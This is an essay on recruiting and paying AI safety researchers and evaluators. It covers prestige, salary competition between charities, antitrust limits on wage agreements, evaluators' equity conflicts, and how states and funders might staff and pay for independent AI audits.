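AI companies now have high standing among scientists. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious prize in mathematics and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Few academics can have needed OpenAI's prestige less, but when someone like him joins, the job looks more respectable to everyone who admires his work. Nonprofits can't easily buy that respectability.

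Some researchers hold a job at an AI company against someone. Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI, wrote an open letter in Transformer to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", urging people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. A nonprofit may now carry more prestige than OpenAI for a researcher whose friends and former teachers agree with Bengio, but probably not for one whose peers mostly build models. An employer therefore can't tell how much salary its reputation is worth to a candidate until it knows whose opinion the candidate cares about.

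Company jobs also do more for a researcher's later career, at least for people who want to stay in industry, because outsiders can't easily get experience with the largest models. Nonprofit researchers can show published work that anyone can read, which is most useful to those who hope to become professors, advise governments or start their own group. These differences should matter more to a new graduate who expects to change jobs several times than to someone who plans to retire in ten years.

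Neither side has a general advantage in location. The companies have offices in more cities than most nonprofits, but a person on a grant can work almost anywhere. Castaneda and colleagues cite a study in which American technology workers would take a 25% pay cut, on average, for a job with remote or hybrid work. Such a worker would value a remote job at $375,000 as much as an office job at $500,000. Companies often paid about the same for both, so an employer that allows remote work may attract candidates without paying more, though they may not accept less.

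How much remote work saves depends on the job. Someone who examines a company's unreleased models may have to work in a secure office, and a beginner may learn less from a mentor over video. Philosophers and mathematicians who already collaborate across continents would lose little by working remotely.

### Influence and unique roles

People who care about safety may value influence more than any of this, but they disagree about where to find it. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models and the document that describes how they should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* discusses the case for safety-minded people to work at such companies. According to the EA Forum Team's summary, Carlsmith thought, with some uncertainty, that working there might be the best way to improve AI safety,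 and planned to leave if that stopped being true. No outside employer could have offered the same job, because only Anthropic decides how its models are trained.

But working inside a company doesn't guarantee influence over it, or even over one's own work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold team won its leaders a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. Within two years the company had moved most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors to other work, according to a Financial Times report that 爱范儿 describes. John Jumper, one of the prizewinners, spent time on an AI coding team and later left for Anthropic. Google said its science team had widened its work without changing direction. A safety researcher who joins a company for one project could also be reassigned, and a nonprofit researcher could lose a project if its funder loses interest.

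Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety. He writes that many safety researchers he knows at the companies want to do the right thing but feel trapped, because less careful people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton wants people outside the companies to be able to see how fast AI is advancing, and thinks METR can help show that independent checks are possible.

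METR can offer researchers a kind of influence that an AI company can't. It has investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and assessed Anthropic's research, and no Anthropic employee could expect OpenAI to open its records to them. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have another unusual role, advising a government. Such roles cost the employer nothing extra in salary, but they are attractive only while the employer has real access and people take its findings seriously.

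METR's shortage of staff also attracts people who care about the effect of their work, because a suitable recruit adds nearly 3% to its workforce without displacing anyone. An employer can tell candidates this for free.

Some people will leave a job they object to even when they would earn more by staying. Mills reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, two months before any of his shares would have vested. A raise probably wouldn't have kept him. We can't tell from his case how many people would do the same, because those who stay for years in jobs that trouble them rarely publish posts about it.

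Wealth may make such moves more common. The average Anthropic employee held $40 million at the listing, which would bring in $1.6 million a year before tax at a 4% return. Someone with that income can choose between a $300,000 job and a $500,000 one mostly for reasons other than pay. A nonprofit may find it easier to recruit an experienced company researcher who is already rich than one who joined the company last year and is still waiting for shares.

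Benton doesn't mention pay in his post. METR's advertised salaries are about as high as Anthropic's, so he may have given up only future shares. His move shows that an unusual role can attract someone from a leading AI company when the salary is close to the market rate, but it isn't evidence that he would have taken the job for half the salary.

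## Competition between employers and the independence of researchers

Joe Benton's move from Anthropic to METR left the number of safety researchers unchanged. If he does more good as an outside evaluator than he did inside the company, the field gained only that difference. The same applies when a higher salary moves someone from one safety group to another.

### Two charities and one researcher

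Suppose a researcher's best outside offer is $250,000 a year, and she would accept the same salary from either of two safety charities. Her work is worth $900,000 a year to Charity A and $700,000 to Charity B. If only A makes an offer, it can hire her for $250,000. If both do, they can outbid each other until B stops at $700,000 and A hires her for slightly more.

B's bids raised her pay by $450,000 without changing where she works. A donor who funds both charities would now pay $450,000 a year more for the same research. If B had already employed her at $250,000, her move to A would gain the field $200,000 worth of research, and her pay would still rise by $450,000. She may donate some of the extra money, but the donor could have used it to hire someone else.

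If the $700,000 offer instead brings in an equally good person who wasn't doing safety research, the field gains the full $900,000 worth of work, which is more than the salary.

### Agreeing to pay less

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that such bidding had already made effective altruism jobs overpaid. Once employers had plenty of funding, each could do more good by offering more for the best candidates, so salaries rose from what people could earn elsewhere towards what their work was worth to the mission. These jobs also offer meaningful work and like-minded colleagues, so the writer thought even the market rate would be more than many people needed. New organisations suffer most, because they can't outbid rich ones at the stage when a good hire matters most. People may also persuade themselves that the best-funded cause is the most important.

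The writer preferred that grantmakers set salaries across a whole field by a common formula. Failing that, employers could adopt the same formula. The writer had no data, and suggested an anonymous survey asking people what pay they had accepted and what they would have accepted.

One commenter replied that these employers pay more than most charities but less than their staff could earn in software or consulting, and far less than the work is worth. Another compared the proposal to Google deciding, in its early years, to pay far below the industry standard because its work did so much good. Google would have lost the self-interested people it needed, this commenter argued, and saved little on the altruistic ones, who could always ask for less or donate the difference.

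The writer conceded that the argument is weaker for computer science jobs, where people can easily go back to better-paid work. Much of AI safety research falls into this category. In the example, the charities can push the researcher's pay down to $250,000 only because nobody else offers her more. If an AI company offers her $600,000 and the charities have agreed to pay at most $250,000, she goes to the company. So the agreement saves money only on people with no better outside offer, who may include philosophers and people who run training programmes.

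Such agreements can also be illegal. US competition law forbids employers who compete for the same workers from fixing wages together or promising not to hire each other's staff, and prosecutors can treat either as a crime. Charities have no general exemption. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over promises not to recruit one another's employees. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle the employees' claims. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million, partly for a similar promise.

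If several grantmakers imposed one salary formula on the groups they fund, the effect could be much the same as a wage agreement between those groups. That might create a legal problem, so the grantmakers would need legal advice first. An employer that decides alone to pay modestly doesn't have this problem.

### Who takes people from whom

METR says it tries not to hire people away from other good work. A mutual promise between METR and Apollo Research to do this would be legally riskier than one employer's own decision. The policy also depends on what counts as other good work, which was the real disagreement in the 2026 dispute over METR's staff.

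The critic who recognised about half of METR's staff list named 14 people and described most of their backgrounds. They included former students at a Berkeley research centre, grantmakers and people who had spent summers on safety fellowships. The person involved in METR's hiring judged that only a few of them had held full-time technical safety jobs. METR had hired one person straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate, and some of the rest had worked in operations or grantmaking. More than one gave up unusually little by joining METR, for personal reasons. METR's side admitted that its original claim was too broad, but still thought METR had done little harm to the supply of technical researchers.

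The critic accepted that narrower claim but still disagreed that technical people are the scarce ones. The critic thought people who can start organisations or explain AI to the public are more valuable, and METR had hired several people with broad experience of that kind.

METR's defender contrasted it with Anthropic, listing 30 people there who had already worked on AI safety for several years. The defender expected the list to contain about two errors. Of the 30, 21 had been on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind and nine had worked at universities or nonprofits. The critic agreed that Anthropic had taken many more experienced people than METR had. But most of the 30 moved from one AI company to another, which didn't directly take anyone from the nonprofits. Outside groups lost the nine, plus anyone who would have joined a nonprofit if Anthropic hadn't existed. A list of past jobs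 can't identify the people in that second group.

These lists come from people's memories, and nobody seems to publish regular figures on moves between nonprofits, governments and AI companies. Individuals have moved both to and from AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Joe Carlsmith moved from a funder to Anthropic.

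### When evaluators own shares

People who move to an AI company usually get shares in it. An employee who evaluates risks and concludes that a new model is too dangerous to release may delay the company's revenue and lower the value of their own shares. In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed on LessWrong that AI companies pay risk evaluators in cash instead of shares.

Since Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, we can roughly estimate how much an employee would lose if a delayed release lowered the share price. Someone with the average stake of about $40 million would lose $400,000, about a year's salary for an alignment researcher, if the price fell 1%, and $2 million if it fell 5%.

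One participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal raised two objections. An evaluator who owns shares and still recommends a delay is giving up money, which makes the warning more convincing. Colleagues may also listen more to someone whose pay works like theirs than to someone they see as part of a rival "AI safety" camp. The participant still favoured cash, given how the companies work.

Someone answered that a company should decide in advance what it will do at each level of risk, so that its response doesn't depend on how loyal the evaluator seems. The participant agreed, but didn't expect companies to manage it. Another weakness in the argument from costly warnings is that colleagues hear only the warnings people gave despite the cost, and never learn about the ones evaluators talked themselves out of because of the money.

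Another proposal was to pay evaluators nothing until they turn out to be right, and then give them a huge prize. One reply pointed out that this would exclude good people who have no other income and make those who stay easier to influence. For the worst risks, proof that the evaluators were right might also come too late for anyone to collect the prize.

An Anthropic employee who owned shares argued in a later discussion that the shares were a tiny source of bias compared with friends, colleagues and the comfort of a high-status job. The employee had never noticed thinking about the shares when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. A critic replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both points seem right, but a company can change its pay much more easily than its employees' friendships.

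Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict. The employee said that Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar of shares that early employees pledge to charity, on up to half of their holding. An early employee with $10 million in shares who pledges half would direct $20 million to charity. If the share price fell by 10%, and the company's contribution fell with it, the employee would lose $500,000 and the charities $2 million. Someone who cares deeply about those charities could have a stronger reason to want a high share price after the pledge than before it.

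Carlsmith accepted his shares for now, and said he might give them up later if his role or the situation changed. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for security, family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He also noted that a cash salary can make people reluctant to annoy their employer. If companies took shares away from safety staff without replacing them, he warned, some strong researchers would choose to build more capable models instead, so companies would have to offer an equal amount of cash.

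Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is easier now that Anthropic's shares have a market price. A company that would have given an evaluator $600,000 in shares can sell them and pay the evaluator the proceeds. But this affects only future pay. An evaluator who already holds $40 million in shares would also have to sell them, once post-listing rules allow it, and might owe a lot of tax. None of the leading AI companies appears to have adopted Scholl's proposal for its own staff.

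### Evaluators outside the companies

Anthropic has a stricter standard for outside evaluators than for its own employees. In October 2026, when it began giving a METR team access like an employee's, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Employees can keep their shares, even though they are more able than outside evaluators to stop a release.

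METR goes further than Anthropic requires. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, which rules out a large and growing source of wealth. AI companies do give it free tokens, the units they use to charge for access to their models. If the 27 people METR lists as technical staff used AI agents as heavily as the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, their tokens would cost about $4 million a year at customer prices. METR would have to find that money elsewhere if the companies ended the arrangement.

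Apollo Research instead charges AI companies for its work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for the market price, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and keeps employees with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of it. The fees provide money for salaries without relying on donors. But Apollo could lose its next contract over a harsh report, and its staff hold shares whose value depends on winning contracts.

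Neither approach deals with the prospect of a job at the company. METR helped develop AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research groups. The AEF-1 checklist includes the question of whether any evaluator currently works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator can answer no a week after leaving the company or while considering a job offer from it.

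METR's assessment of Anthropic shortly before the stock market listing included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". METR's *Frontier Risk Report* credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, one of the companies it examined, and the checklist didn't mention the earlier job.

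Disclosure periods at scientific journals are longer. At *PNAS*, for example, competing interests from the previous 48 months are relevant. Under that rule, Benton, who left Anthropic in August 2026, would have to declare his old job until August 2030. He could still evaluate the company, and readers could take his history into account.

An AI company's competitors may also have influence over its outside assessors. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, but wouldn't forbid Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

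Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives worry that the whole field is too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards for financial auditors, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

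AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that former company employees know best how to test the models. They have a point, because an evaluator with no connections in the field might also miss the most important problems. A better response may be to recruit more people from outside the field, as Schons and colleagues tried to do among IT consultancies.

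Pay affects some of these conflicts more than others. METR's salaries are already close to Anthropic's, so a raise would only slightly reduce the appeal of a company job that comes with millions of dollars in shares. A two-year ban on joining the evaluated company would help more, but an evaluator who could earn $500,000 a year more there would lose up to $1 million. If there is a 20% chance that they would want to move after four years, the ban costs them $200,000 on average, and they might ask METR for another $50,000 a year to compensate.

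### Finding enough auditors

Governments are about to need many more of these researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public information isn't enough to verify AI companies' safety claims, because many details have to stay secret and experts have to interpret them. Financial auditors already work this way, reading confidential accounts and publishing conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

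Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of AI companies against their own safety promises. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objected that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. A Massachusetts bill goes further and would require annual audits, plus independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that is unlikely to pass in this Congress, would require auditors to judge whether the largest companies' precautions are good enough, as well as whether the companies keep their promises.

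Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills for a system as demanding as the one in Massachusetts, and that training them may take longer than many supporters expect. Kevin Frazier, the University of Texas professor who chose not to work at an AI company, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. Nat Purser works on policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits. She called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one.

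For its work at Anthropic, METR was to have six employees with access to the company. At that rate, five companies would need 30 people, and METR had 35 staff that summer, including those in operations. In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four groups of outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

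If several states require audits at once, auditors will probably bid for one another's staff, like the two charities. Much of the new money would then go to higher pay for existing evaluators, as Goolsbee found when the US government spent more on research. METR and the AI Security Institute could lose people to private auditors without any increase in total testing. A law that started with a few audits and added more each year would leave time to train people.

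Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that a bill she is drafting would have the government do some of the auditing until enough independent auditors exist. The government would then face the same shortage of auditors, and it usually pays less. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governments currently struggle to supply the expertise and investment needed to oversee AI agents.

Public bodies can still hire people despite low pay. A participant in the dispute about METR believed that the AI Security Institute was a lot larger than either METR or Apollo, so it must attract a good number of people at its current salaries. We can't tell from its size how many people turned it down for more money, how long its staff will stay, or whether it can hire people senior enough to challenge a company's own experts.

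### Who should pay for oversight

Governments and funders could pay for oversight in several ways. All of them can raise salaries, but each creates a different conflict of interest.

| Arrangement | Effect on recruitment | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Special public pay scale | Lets a government pay more than its usual salaries | Staff may hope for a job at a company they test |
| Secondment from an AI company | Lends the government people it couldn't afford | They may keep their shares and expect to return |
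| Fee from each company to an auditor it chooses | Lets auditors charge enough to pay market salaries | The auditor wants the company's next contract |
| Compulsory levy on AI companies | Gives auditors a steady income | Companies may lobby to cut the levy or weaken the auditor |
| Pooled donations | Lets nonprofits pay well without company money | Donors may own shares in AI companies |

The UK's technical allowance works like a special pay scale, but still leaves researchers' pay far below Anthropic's. A government could close more of the gap, though it might then have to defend paying a young engineer more than a minister. A later government could also cut the allowance.

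Secondments are the cheapest way to get someone who knows a company's systems, but they also make independence hardest to ensure. An engineer on loan from OpenAI to a government may benefit from a harsh report on Anthropic or a mild one on OpenAI. Borrowing people from universities or nonprofits avoids most of these conflicts of interest, but it doesn't add anyone to the field, and those employers have few people to spare.

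A levy has worked in other industries. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US nonprofit that inspects financial auditors, gets most of its budget from a compulsory fee on listed companies. Its staff aren't federal employees, so it isn't bound by government pay scales. Drug companies also pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products, and critics have long worried that this makes the agency too eager to please them.

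The sums for AI would be small by the companies' standards. If 100 auditors each cost $800,000 a year, including computing, the total would be $80 million, as much as two average Anthropic employees held in shares at the listing. Who chooses the auditor matters more. If a public body collects the levy and assigns auditors, a company can't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, but it may still be able to withhold access. Gyges makes this criticism of METR's arrangement, in which Anthropic can take back any authority it gives. To prevent this, a law would have to guarantee auditors access as well as money.

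Pooled donations are closest to METR's current arrangement. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and funds that combine gifts from many people, and it also receives money from the AI Security Institute and a small contract with the EU AI Office. With so many sources, no single donor can easily dictate its conclusions. But many of them may share interests, and Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 doesn't require an evaluator's donors to disclose stakes in AI companies. Funders have some rules for their own staff. Coefficient Giving, for example, forbids its employees to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, but this rule covers the people who recommend grants, not everyone whose money pays for them.
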